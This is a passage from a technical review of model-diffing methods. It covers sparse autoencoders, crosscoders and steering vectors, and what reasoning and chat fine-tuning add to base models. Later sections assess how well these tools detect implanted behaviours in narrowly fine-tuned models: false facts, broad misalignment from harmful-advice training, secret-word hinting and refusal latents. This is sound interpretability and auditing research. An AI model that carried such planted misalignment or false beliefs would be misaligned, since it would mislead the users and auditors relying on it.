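The largest of 16,384 such values is on average about four standard deviations above zero, or 0.066. The reported medians, from 0.0655 to 0.0671, are almost exactly what chance would produce. The averages are slightly higher, probably because a few dozen features in each dictionary match a base feature fairly well.

His second measure has the same problem. He compared the 256 main directions of each dictionary and found an average angle of 74° between the two sets, but two random sets of that size in 3,584 dimensions would be about 77° apart.

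New features would produce a match at chance level, but so would a poorly trained dictionary, because training starts from random directions and a rarely active feature may hardly move from its starting point. Only about 10 to 42 features were active on an average token, and Prasanth K trained each dictionary on about a million tokens. He acknowledges that he did not compare two dictionaries trained separately on the base model. If those also matched each other at about 0.07, the result would not be evidence about LoRA.

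The method can also make an old feature look new, as crosscoders sometimes do. Suppose tuning weakens a base feature from 3.0 to 2.5. The difference is −0.5 along that feature's direction, so a dictionary of differences would learn the opposite direction, which has a cosine of −1 with the original. Prasanth K looked for the largest positive cosine and would have missed this match. Google's dictionary can't represent the change either, because its features can only have positive activations. This may partly explain why its reconstruction errors were larger than the differences themselves. In Galichin and colleagues' study, by contrast, base-model dictionaries reconstructed the whole activations of chat models fairly well.

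The difference also does not isolate the adapter's own output, BAx. Prasanth K equates the two, but they are equal only before any other layer has processed the change. At layer 38, the difference includes the output of every earlier adapter and the resulting changes in the frozen layers' outputs. In his rank-4 model, its average size grew from 18 at layer 5 to 321 at layer 38. Some of the features in the difference at late layers could therefore belong entirely to the base model and only be activated by the adapter.

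The adapters were a poor test case because the tuned models gave the same outputs as the base model on the test prompts, so there was no change in behaviour for the features to explain. A mismatch with the base dictionary can also occur after full fine-tuning. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, updated all the weights of a small Gemma model and found that its feature activations could change substantially while the raw activations kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.96.

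A better test would use Nuti and colleagues' fine-tuning component at each layer, which contains only what that layer's adapter changed. Researchers could compare it with the base dictionary in both the positive and negative directions, and compare two separately trained base dictionaries with each other to see how close a match to expect. If a feature still looked new, they could remove it from the tuned model to see whether the behaviour depended on it, and add it to the base model to see whether the later pretrained layers could already use it.

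## Reasoning models trained by reinforcement or by imitation

Reasoning models write out many steps before they answer, and often stop to check a result or abandon an approach. Base models seldom do this. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to produce the same behaviour in base models by adding vectors to their activations. Unlike most model diffing, this approach is constructive. If a base model with a small, known addition performs like the tuned model, the base model must already have had the rest of the skill.

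Developers train reasoning models mainly by reinforcement learning on the models' own solutions, or by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen steps the model already takes occasionally, while distillation can show it steps it would almost never take. One might therefore expect distillation to add more that is new to the model.

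### A base model that writes and a reasoning model that prompts it

The method starts with a list of the kinds of step a reasoning model takes. Venhoff and colleagues averaged activations over each of about 430,000 sentences of reasoning and trained a sparse autoencoder on these averages. They kept its dictionary to between 5 and 50 entries, far fewer than usual, so that each entry would represent a type of sentence. A language model then named the types, for example "Problem Decomposition". When a person labelled 15 types independently, 8 labels matched the language model's and 6 matched partly. The person tended to name the subject ("Calculate physical properties") where the language model named a function ("Applying Known Formulas"), so some types may reflect a topic more than a way of reasoning.

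Next, the base model read the reasoning model's solutions, and the researchers marked every token where its own first choice would have been different. At those tokens they changed its activation h to

h + α(h, c) · V_c,

where c is the type of step, V_c is a vector for that type, and α is a strength that a small network computes from h. Training adjusted the vectors and the network to make the reasoning model's next token more likely. The base model's weights stayed fixed.

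To solve a new problem, the base model generates the solution while the reasoning model processes the same text. The autoencoder classifies the reasoning model's activations to detect which type of step should come next, and the hybrid adds the matching vector to the base model's activations. In one example, the problem was to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for x from 0 to 1. The base model alone got it wrong. The hybrid first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and gave the correct answer, 17.

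### Results for nine pairs

Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models the hybrid closed:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base).

In the study's ICML 2026 version, the hybrid recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for models trained by imitation. The table lists the nine pairs and the share of tokens at which the hybrid added a vector. The R1-Distill models learned from DeepSeek R1's solutions, the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models were trained by reinforcement learning, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B had both kinds of training.

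| Base model | Reasoning model | Training | Steered on GSM8K | Steered on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | Imitation | 15.8% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | Imitation | 17.6% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-14B | Imitation | 15.0% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | Imitation | 23.3% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement | 7.1% | 5.9% |
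| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement | 8.8% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | Reinforcement | 6.9% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | Reinforcement | 11.5% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | Both | 28.6% | 22.7% |

The hybrid steered about 5% to 12% of tokens for the models trained by reinforcement and 12% to 23% for the distilled models, where it achieved less.

The three 32B pairs make the fairest comparison because they share a base model. An earlier 2025 version of the study tested two of them with a somewhat different hybrid. On MATH500, the hybrid guided by QwQ raised accuracy from 63.4% to 84.4%, recovering 91% of the gap between the base model and QwQ (86.4%). The hybrid guided by R1-Distill-32B raised accuracy from 59.4% to 74.6%, recovering 57% of the gap between the base model and R1-Distill-32B (86.0%). On GSM8K, the hybrid guided by R1-Distill-32B recovered more of its gap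 than the one guided by QwQ, but the base model was already within four points of both reasoning models, so small differences in accuracy produce large differences in recovery.

In that earlier version, from 2025, recovery for the four distilled models averaged 34% on MATH500. The low figure for distillation evidently depends on how researchers build and test the hybrid. The later version also changed the prompts, giving the base model only the question while instructing the reasoning models to reason step by step. Giving the base model the same instruction might therefore have closed part of the gap that the hybrid closes. The difference in prompts probably can't explain the whole result, because the earlier version did ask the base model to reason in steps and still found a high recovery for QwQ.

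### Why recovery might be low

High recovery is fairly good evidence that the base model already had the skill. Fifteen or so vectors can't contain the solutions to hundreds of different problems, so most of what is needed to solve them must come from the base model. Low recovery has at least two possible explanations: distillation may have built something new, or one vector per type of step may be too crude to bring out what the base model can do.

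Several signs suggest that the vectors are too crude. With R1-Distill-14B on MATH500, 82% of the steered tokens belonged to a single type, "Problem Restatement". A hybrid that mostly pushes the base model to restate the problem is a poor test of whether the base model could check its work. The researchers also cut off the training solutions at 2,048 tokens. Distilled models often write much more, so the vectors may have missed the later checking and backtracking. The rank-1 adapters described earlier recovered most of the benefit of imitating R1 with a very small update, though it acted in every layer.

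Imitation may also change a model's predictions at more tokens than reinforcement learning does. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared the next-token predictions of Qwen2.5-32B before and after training, on text that the tuned model had written. After reinforcement learning, more than 83% of predictions were almost unchanged with one method and more than 98% with another. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more predictions, throughout the response. Some of those changes could be stylistic, but a hybrid that steers only some tokens would still have more changes to reproduce.

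The team then had the base model solve competition problems from AIME 2024, and replaced its token with the reinforcement-trained model's wherever the two models' predictions differed substantially. Replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens, about 38 per solution, raised accuracy from 8% to the trained model's level of 25%. A more strongly trained model scored about 44%, and matching it required replacing about 280 tokens per solution, or 7.8%. In both cases, the trained model's first choice at the replaced positions was usually among the base model's top three. This supports the idea that reinforcement learning mostly selects among things the base model might have written anyway.

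The same substitution could be tried with a distilled model. If substituting a few percent of the distilled model's tokens were enough for the base model to match it, the crude vectors would be the likelier cause of the low recovery. If the base model still failed after the distilled model had chosen the start of each important step, distillation would probably have added an ability to carry out those steps.

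### What the vectors add themselves

The hybrid is not quite an untouched base model, because its vectors come from training on the reasoning model's text. In Qwen2.5-32B, 15 vectors and the network that sets their strength would have about 2.7 million trained values. Nearly all of these are in the network, which can only make a vector stronger or weaker, but can learn when to apply it by doing so.

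Experiments that train steering vectors without a reasoning model to imitate give some idea of what such vectors learn. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained only steering vectors, using reinforcement learning, and matched the maths scores of fully trained models. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues then trained one vector at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector in the last layer closed more than half of the gap to full training. It mainly made "To" more likely as the first word of a solution. Placing "To" after the prompt gave the base model about 75% of the vector's improvement.

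That vector changed how the answer began and did not trigger checking or any other particular kind of step. Two opening tokens had similarly raised base Olmo's maths score in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Vectors in earlier layers worked differently, and the 2025 hybrid added its vectors about a third of the way through the network, so this finding may not apply to the hybrid. Still, the result shows that a vector optimised for the right output can improve reasoning without corresponding to a reasoning skill.

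Tests on the 2025 hybrid suggest that some of its gain was similarly general. The hybrid also had a vector trained on random samples of reasoning to capture general features such as writing in the first person. With QwQ on MATH500, this vector alone raised accuracy from 63.4% to 76.8%, almost two thirds of the full hybrid's gain. Adding the vectors for specific steps, but choosing the type at random, gave 77.8%. Choosing the right type gave 84.4%, so timing accounted for only about a third of the improvement.

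The earlier hybrid also tried several steering strengths for each token and kept the result to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. The reasoning model therefore helped choose the words, and the substitution experiment shows that a few well-chosen words can have a large effect. The later version's high recovery for the ORZ models is more convincing because the small network sets the steering strength.

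A stricter test would use directions that nobody has optimised to produce the reasoning model's output.

### Backtracking in a distilled model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, used such a direction to study backtracking, where a model drops one line of reasoning and tries another. They took solutions written by R1-Distill-Llama-8B and had GPT-4o mark where the model backtracked. They then gave the same text to its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and computed

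v = mean activation shortly before backtracking − mean activation overall.

The direction worked best when computed from layer 10 activations roughly 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began. It therefore reflects something that precedes the word "Wait", and it did not directly raise that word's probability.

Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. The distilled model's own direction had about the same effect, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. But neither direction made the base model backtrack. By the two-step test used in these cases, the representation existed before tuning, and tuning connected it to a new behaviour.

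The direction is only part of the mechanism. It was active in much of the text, sometimes without any backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracked when it was absent. Ward and colleagues measured backtracking indirectly by counting "wait" and "hmm", although they checked this measure against human and GPT-4o judgements. Random noise also made those words more frequent, but less so than the direction did. The study covered only one distilled model.

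Base models may still be able to backtrack, even though this one did not respond. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that pretrained models reflected on their own work in about 0.6% of cases on MATH500, and that their activations distinguished reflective from unreflective text. Reinforcement learning could make such a rare behaviour common, but adding the direction was not enough to produce it in Llama.

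### How one step leads to the next

A model could also keep its old skills and use them in a different order. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, looked for such a change in three distilled models and QwQ-32B. They recorded the activation at the end of each sentence, compressed it to a short vector z, and fitted a model in which a hidden state s determines how z changes:

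z₍ₜ₊₁₎ = A_s zₜ + b_s + noise.

Each state has its own A and b, and a table gives the probability of moving from one state to another. The researchers call the states latent policy states. Some correspond to recognisable activities. For example, in the distilled 1.5B model, one state covered 78% of the sentences that dealt with uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work.

After reasoning training, the transition table was further from random in all four pairs, as measured by the average distance between each row and a row in which every state is equally likely. In the Qwen2.5-14B pair, this average distance rose from 0.43 to 0.58.

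The number of states can affect this measure. The 14B base model used about three states and the distilled model about six, and both stayed in the same state from one sentence to the next about 77% of the time. If all other moves were random, the distance would be about 0.78 − 1/3 = 0.45 with three states and 0.77 − 1/6 = 0.60 with six, close to the reported values. The extra states could therefore account for almost all of the increase. When Harrasse and colleagues fixed the number of states at five, the distance was still larger in each of the three distilled models on all four benchmarks, but the average difference in the 14B pair shrank to about 0.09.

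A more serious problem is that each model was processing its own text. Reasoning models generate different text, so their activations would follow a different sequence even if both models processed the same sentence identically. Restricting the comparison to problems that both models solved does not remove this difference. The states could be fitted again while the base model processes the reasoning model's solutions, as Ward and colleagues did for their direction. This would show how much of the change comes from the model and how much from the text.

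Harrasse and colleagues also steered base models toward the transitions of their reasoning versions. They used problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts, and the steered models solved between 22% and 60% of these within eight new attempts. The baseline is zero only because they selected problems the base model had failed. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 66% chance of failing eight times in a row. Even after those failures, it has a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in the next eight attempts without steering. The experiment needed a fresh set of unsteered attempts to show how much the steering contributed.

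Overall, they interpret their results as a reorganisation of a scaffold that the base model already had. States fitted to a reasoning model still predicted the base model's activations fairly well, with an average loss of fit of 17%, compared with 25% in the reverse direction. However, when they fine-tuned Llama on R1's solutions and tracked the change, they concluded that the structure was not inherited from pretraining. On MATH500, the number of states in use rose from about two to nine in the first quarter of training. Both conclusions could hold if the representations came from pretraining but fine-tuning produced most of their organisation.

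### Can the three studies be reconciled?

All three studies include Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version, and their results for that pair are consistent. The base model has a representation that precedes backtracking but doesn't use it to backtrack. Distillation could have connected this representation to later steps, which would also change how one state follows another. If so, adding a vector to the base model would help little on hard problems, because the base model lacks that connection. In the 2025 version of the hybrid experiment, recovery for this pair was only 3.5% on MATH500, compared with 56% on GSM8K.

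This account is plausible, but no experiment has tested it as a whole, and only Venhoff and colleagues provide evidence for the contrast between reinforcement and imitation. Ward and colleagues studied no model trained by reinforcement. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that rewarding whole solutions encourages a model to stay in one state for longer, but none of their model pairs differed only by reinforcement learning. Repeating the backtracking experiment on ORZ-7B and its base model would be a useful next step. If the direction made both models backtrack, reinforcement learning would probably have left an existing connection in place and made ORZ-7B use it more often.

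Distillation does not seem to replace the pretrained model's mechanisms either. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found that after imitation training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B relied on additional attention heads, which extended the existing components. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) located neurons that mattered for reasoning in that model's instruction-tuned version. Strengthening the same neurons in R1-Distill-1.5B improved its reasoning. So even when imitation training adds components, an explanation of the resulting model will probably have to include older parts of the network.

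Suppose an ORZ model and an R1-Distill model both write "Wait, let me check that" and then find an arithmetic error. The ORZ model is more likely to be using a skill the base model already had, but at a new time. In the distilled model, the checking may depend on connections that imitation created, or the model may have learned the phrase separately from the skill. A researcher could test these possibilities by giving the base model the same solution up to and including that phrase. If the base model finds the error as often as the tuned model does, training mainly taught the model when to check, but if it finds the error less often, training probably improved the checking itself.

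Nguyen and colleagues' models learned by imitation, from written examples, to reason about safety before refusing. Even if their base models already represented harm, the step from recognising it to weighing it in a written argument may be new.

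## Comparisons that credit chat training with concepts the base model had

Most of the comparisons so far began with a behaviour researchers chose in advance, such as refusal or backtracking. With a crosscoder, researchers don't have to choose a behaviour first. It learns a single dictionary of concepts for a base model and its tuned version, and researchers can then list the concepts that seem to exist only in the tuned model. The first such lists contained many errors. Minder and colleagues found that, in Gemma-2-2B, about two thirds of the concepts listed as exclusive to the chat model were also substantially present in the base model.

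### One code and two decoders

The method comes from Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note from Anthropic that describes its own results on comparing models as very preliminary. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations of two models on the same text. For each dictionary entry j, called a latent, it computes a single strength from both:

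fⱼ = ReLU(pⱼ · h_base + qⱼ · h_chat + kⱼ).

Here h_base and h_chat are the two models' activations at the same layer and token, pⱼ, qⱼ and kⱼ come from training, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from the same strengths:

rebuilt h_base = Σⱼ fⱼbⱼ + constant

rebuilt h_chat = Σⱼ fⱼcⱼ + constant.

Each latent therefore has a direction bⱼ in the base model and a direction cⱼ in the chat model. If a concept matters only to the chat model, the crosscoder has no use for bⱼ, and its length should shrink to zero. Researchers compare the two lengths with

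Δⱼ = ½ [ 1 + (‖cⱼ‖ − ‖bⱼ‖) / max(‖cⱼ‖, ‖bⱼ‖) ],

which is 1 when bⱼ is zero and ½ when the lengths are equal. Minder and colleagues call a latent "chat-only" if Δ is at least 0.9, so bⱼ can be up to a fifth as long as cⱼ.

A concept that the base model lacks should have a zero base decoder, but a zero base decoder can also have other causes, so it does not by itself show that the base model lacks the concept.

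### Why a shared concept can get a zero decoder

The original crosscoder minimises the squared error of both reconstructions plus a penalty,

μ Σⱼ fⱼ(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖),

where μ sets its weight. This is an L1 penalty, which grows in direct proportion to the size of each contribution and so pushes small ones all the way to zero.

Suppose a concept contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activation and 0.2 units to the base model's, and μ is 0.5. If the crosscoder rebuilds an amount s of the base contribution, that part of the loss is (0.2 − s)² + 0.5s. Rebuilding all of it gives a loss of 0.1, while rebuilding none gives 0.04, the minimum. The base decoder therefore goes to zero, and the 0.2 units end up in the reconstruction error. The chat contribution is large enough to be rebuilt, but only at a strength of 0.75. Minder and colleagues call the base decoder's drop to zero Complete Shrinkage.

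Adding the two lengths makes the problem worse. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues point out in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the sum encourages latents to belong to one model, whereas using the length of both decoders combined into one vector does not. If cⱼ has length 1, lengthening bⱼ from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.1 to the sum but only about 0.005 to the length of the combined vector. The sum therefore helps to reveal model-specific concepts but can also create false ones.

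The second error, Latent Decoupling, happens when the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a chat-only latent and a base-only latent. If both models represent the concept with a direction of length 1 and it fires at strength 2, a single shared latent incurs a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, before multiplying by μ. Two separate latents that fire together incur the same penalty, 2 × (0 + 1) + 2 × (1 + 0) = 4. Both options reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss does not favor the shared latent, which is the correct one.

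Training can even favor the split if the concept sometimes appears in only one of the models. An accurate description would then need three latents, one for the shared uses and one for each model's separate uses. The split achieves the same loss with two latents, which frees a place in the dictionary.

Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). Some pairs often fired together, as decoupling predicts. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mostly on different text, which suggests that both models had the concept but used it in different contexts.

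A variant called BatchTopK largely avoids both errors. It keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text, up to a fixed average number per token, instead of penalising size. A small base decoder therefore carries no penalty, and splitting a concept uses two of the limited activations when one would be enough.

### Latent Scaling

To check a supposedly chat-only latent, Minder and colleagues look for its chat direction in the base model's activations. They find the multiple β that fits best over many inputs xᵢ:

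β_base = argmin_β Σᵢ ‖β fⱼ(xᵢ)cⱼ − h_base(xᵢ)‖².

If cⱼ has length 1, the solution is

β_base = Σᵢ fⱼ(xᵢ) [cⱼ · h_base(xᵢ)] / Σᵢ fⱼ(xᵢ)².

They compute β_chat in the same way and take the ratio ν = β_base / β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Dividing by β_chat helps because even a new direction can overlap slightly with old ones.

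Suppose a latent fires at 1, 2 and 3 on three inputs. Along its direction, the base activations carry 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, and the chat activations carry 1, 2 and 3. Then

β_base = (1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.8 + 3 × 1.2) / (1² + 2² + 3²) = 5.6/14 = 0.4

β_chat = (1 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 3) / 14 = 1.

The ratio is 0.4, so the concept is two fifths as strong in the base model as in the chat model, even if its base decoder has a length of zero.

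A ratio of 0.4 can mean that the base model represents the concept more weakly or on fewer inputs. For example, if a latent fires at 1 on five inputs, and the base model represents the concept at full strength on two of them and not at all on the other three, β_base is 2/5.

Latent Scaling can also identify which error occurred. The base activation is the sum of what the crosscoder reconstructed and what it missed, so the researchers compute a separate ratio for each part. If the concept is in the missed part, the cause is Complete Shrinkage. If it is in the reconstructed part, the cause is Latent Decoupling, because other latents already account for the concept.

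### How many chat-only concepts survived

Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders of both kinds on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and its chat version, using 100 million tokens of web pages and conversations. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active on a typical token. They also compared two Llama models with their chat versions, and two already tuned models with versions that had been trained further. In the table, a latent counts as false if its ratio was above 0.6.

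| What the tuned model added | L1: exclusive to tuned model | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive to tuned model | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat training (Gemma-2-2B) | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Chat training (Llama-3.1-8B) | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Chat training (Llama-3.2-1B) | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Medical training (Gemma-2-2B chat) | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning (R1-Distill-1.5B) | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

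The number of false latents depends on the cutoff. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, only 201 latents had both ratios below 0.4, but 2,970 had both below 0.8. Most of the supposedly chat-only concepts were therefore present in the base model, but weaker or rarer. A researcher who credited chat training with creating them would be wrong, though the training may well have strengthened them.

A good diffing method should also identify the latents that matter for behaviour. To test this on 512 conversations, the researchers fed the base model's middle-layer activations into the later layers of Gemma's chat model, with the chat version of selected latents swapped in. They then measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. They used the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ, to match the number on the L1 list. On the second to tenth tokens of a response, swapping in the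 more chat-specific half of these latents reduced the divergence by 50%, while swapping in the other half reduced it by 6%.

In the L1 crosscoder, latents with a high Δ did no better than latents with a low Δ. When the researchers ranked the same latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as the top half in BatchTopK. The L1 crosscoder therefore also contained useful latents, but the researchers could not identify them from the decoder lengths.

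The 50% reduction comes from all 1,588 latents in the better half, so it cannot be credited to the 134 chat-only latents alone. The swap also uses latent strengths that the crosscoder computes from both models' activations, so it carries over some information from the chat model about when each latent should fire.

An explanation based only on the dictionary's named concepts would also miss much of what chat training changed. Swapping in every latent cut the divergence by 78% on the early tokens, where chat training changes predictions most, but by only 59% over whole responses. Swapping in the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct worked slightly better there than swapping in all the latents.

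### Concepts that fire on the chat template

About 40% of the chat-only latents in Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder fired mainly on the chat template's tokens. To test how much these tokens matter, Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations there and the base model's everywhere else. This brought predictions at least as close to the chat model's as swapping in the more chat-specific half of the latents did.

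The base model has probably seen few or none of these template tokens, so it is unlikely to have learned to collect information at them. A latent can therefore look chat-only when both models compute the same concept at different tokens. For example, one chat-only latent fires when a user asks for a summary, and about half of its activations are on template tokens. The base model can presumably recognise such requests too.

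Researchers could test this by giving the base model the same conversation in a plain-text layout and looking for the concept at the word "summarise" and where the reply begins. If the concept appeared at either place, chat training would have moved or copied it to a new token.

The template cannot explain all the false latents. Minder and colleagues replaced several of Llama's special markers with ordinary tokens, and the L1 crosscoders still produced many false chat-only latents. But the template does seem to affect the total number of chat-only latents. When another group trained an L1 crosscoder on the same Gemma models without the chat template, 1.6% of its latents were chat-only, compared with 4.3% in Minder and colleagues' version. The other group's crosscoder also had a much smaller dictionary, which could account for part of the difference.

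### New concepts and old concepts in new places

Several of Gemma's chat-only latents concern refusal, and they have different triggers. One fires on a question about building a bomb but not on a hostile remark about French people, and another does the reverse. When the researchers added the first to the question "How do I make cheese?", Gemma replied that it "cannot provide instructions for making cheese at home". Adding the second produced a warning about stereotypes. Both replies then went on to discuss making cheese.

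These latents clearly affect refusal, and they passed the Latent Scaling test. But Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a new concept from an old one that now fires on different inputs, so these results don't establish that chat training taught Gemma to recognise requests for dangerous instructions.

The formula for β shows why. Suppose the worked example has a fourth input on which the latent does not fire, but the base model's activation still has 5 units along the latent's direction. This input adds 0 × 5 to the numerator and 0² to the denominator, so β_base is still 0.4. If the base model used the direction only on inputs like this, β_base would be 0 and the concept would count as fully chat-specific.

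This may well apply to refusal. Galichin and colleagues found that the refusal direction in the same chat model is partly made up of base-model features that have gained new triggers. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw a similar effect in simulated data, where concepts that rarely fired in both models at the same time were classified as exclusive to each model.

Minder and colleagues ruled out near-duplicates for BatchTopK. None of its chat-only latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any latent that was shared or leaned toward the base model. A chat-only direction could still combine several old features without closely resembling any of them.

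A more direct test would be to run the base model on a large amount of ordinary text and collect the passages where its activations extend furthest along the bomb latent's direction. If those passages had an obvious theme, and removing the direction made the base model worse at predicting them, that would show the model already used the direction before chat training. Otherwise, the case that chat training introduced a new concept would be stronger.

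### Missing what tuning added

Crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake and miss concepts that only one model has. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain that a shared latent incurs the penalty twice but also reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is twice that of a latent exclusive to one model. Their crosscoders had far fewer latents than the models had concepts, and the available latents tended to go to shared concepts. Latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to a mixture of unrelated contexts. Apparently a concept in only one model had to be combined with others in a single latent to be represented.

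BatchTopK has the same bias. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, and so beats a chat-only latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. They tried to remove the bias by letting each model select its own latents. This produced more chat-only latents, but the extra ones suffered from decoupling. The 134 chat-only latents in Gemma are therefore mostly genuine, but the crosscoder may have missed others. The zeros for medical training and reinforcement learning are similarly weak evidence that this training added nothing.

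Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve part of the dictionary for each model by fixing the other model's decoder at zero. In simulations with known answers, this recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually also marked more shared concepts as exclusive. They consider that a good trade-off for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than flagging a harmless one. It is a worse trade-off for someone who wants to know what fine-tuning added, because each false positive credits fine-tuning with a concept the base model already had.

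### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, set out to find changes that contribute little to the reconstruction error but have a large effect on behaviour. They set aside 20% of the latents for shared concepts and use the other 80%, the set N, to predict the difference between the two models' activations. The extra loss is

‖(h_tuned − h_start) − Σ_{j in N} fⱼ(cⱼ − bⱼ)‖²,

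where h_start comes from the model before the extra tuning and bⱼ and cⱼ are the decoders for the starting and tuned models. Shared latents are excluded from this sum, so they can't absorb the difference. The training data also includes answers that each model wrote to ordinary prompts. Both models read all of these answers, which makes differences in their behaviour more visible in the activations.

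The researchers tested the method on ten models with narrow fine-tuning. Some had learned false facts, such as bad advice about baking cakes, and others had become broadly misaligned after training on harmful advice. One gave hints about a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers. For each model, they examined the three latents whose decoders were weighted most toward the fine-tuned version. They counted a success if steering with a latent and reading the texts that activated it both pointed to the trained behaviour.

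By this standard, Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. The next best method, a BatchTopK version of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' proposal to designate some latents as shared, succeeded on six. Standard BatchTopK succeeded on four by the paper's count. The standard was fairly generous. For example, the cat model counted as a success for Delta-Crosscoder even though steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts.

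Kassem and colleagues also compared a Llama model with an identical copy of itself. Every latent reserved for differences had nearly equal decoders, so the method did not show a false difference. This control is useful but easy to pass. Comparing two models that had received different but irrelevant training would be a harder test of whether the method picks out the change that matters.

Finding a latent also doesn't show that the tuning created it. Adding the misalignment latent to the starting model often made its answers misaligned, which suggests that later layers could already use that direction. In the same models, the researchers found a second latent that controlled refusal, and steering with it made both the starting and tuned models refuse harmless requests. The Llama starting model had already been chat-trained, so the narrow tuning probably altered an existing refusal mechanism.

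The false facts need a different explanation. Before steering, the starting model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but afterwards it agreed. It probably did not learn this falsehood in pretraining. The direction may instead favour talk of very hot ovens, or agreement with claims about them.

### Why narrow tests may be too easy

Narrow training leaves a strong trace in a model's activations, even on text that has nothing to do with the training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* shows this in 33 models of the same four types. The researchers ran each model and its starting version on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They then converted these averages into words, and separately added the averages to the tuned model's activations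 as it wrote. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, the words included "Culinary", and adding the averages produced text about baking.

An AI agent with access to these results identified the general subject of the training in 91% of the models, using at most five prompts per pair. An agent that could only talk to the models identified it in 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The trace looks like overfitting. Every training document concerns the same subject, so a model can reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time. When the researchers replaced the tuned model's activation along the trace with the starting model's, predictions got worse on the training documents in all three models tested and improved on ordinary web text in two of them.

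The same study found that ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind. The narrow trace was still readable when the researchers compared a narrowly tuned chat model with the original base model, a difference that included all of the chat training, and the agent did about as well as before.

Delta-Crosscoder's ten successes may therefore be weak evidence of how it would perform on chat training. All ten models had narrow training, and a method can do well on them by finding one strong signal that is present almost everywhere. Simply averaging and subtracting activations already does this. In Kassem and colleagues' own comparison, Delta-Crosscoder scored about as well as the subtraction method on false facts, misalignment and the secret word, and lower on the cat model. Its latents are still convenient for steering, and it needs no agent to question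 the models. But the test does not show that it can separate dozens of weaker changes that appear only in particular contexts, which chat training seems to produce in Gemma.

The trace mostly disappears when the training data includes enough unrelated text. With equal amounts of web text and false documents, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the score for naming only the general subject. The models still learned the false facts to some extent, though Llama learned them less well. Running Delta-Crosscoder on models trained on this mix would be a harder test, because it would show whether the method can find a learned behaviour without the constant trace.

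The Python refusal is closer to this harder case. Si and colleagues' training data was mostly ordinary instructions, and the link between "kill" and an apology matters only when a word like "kill" appears. Averages over random web text would probably miss it. A crosscoder might capture it if its training text included enough harmless questions with such words, but the evidence so far from narrowly tuned models gives little reason to expect that.
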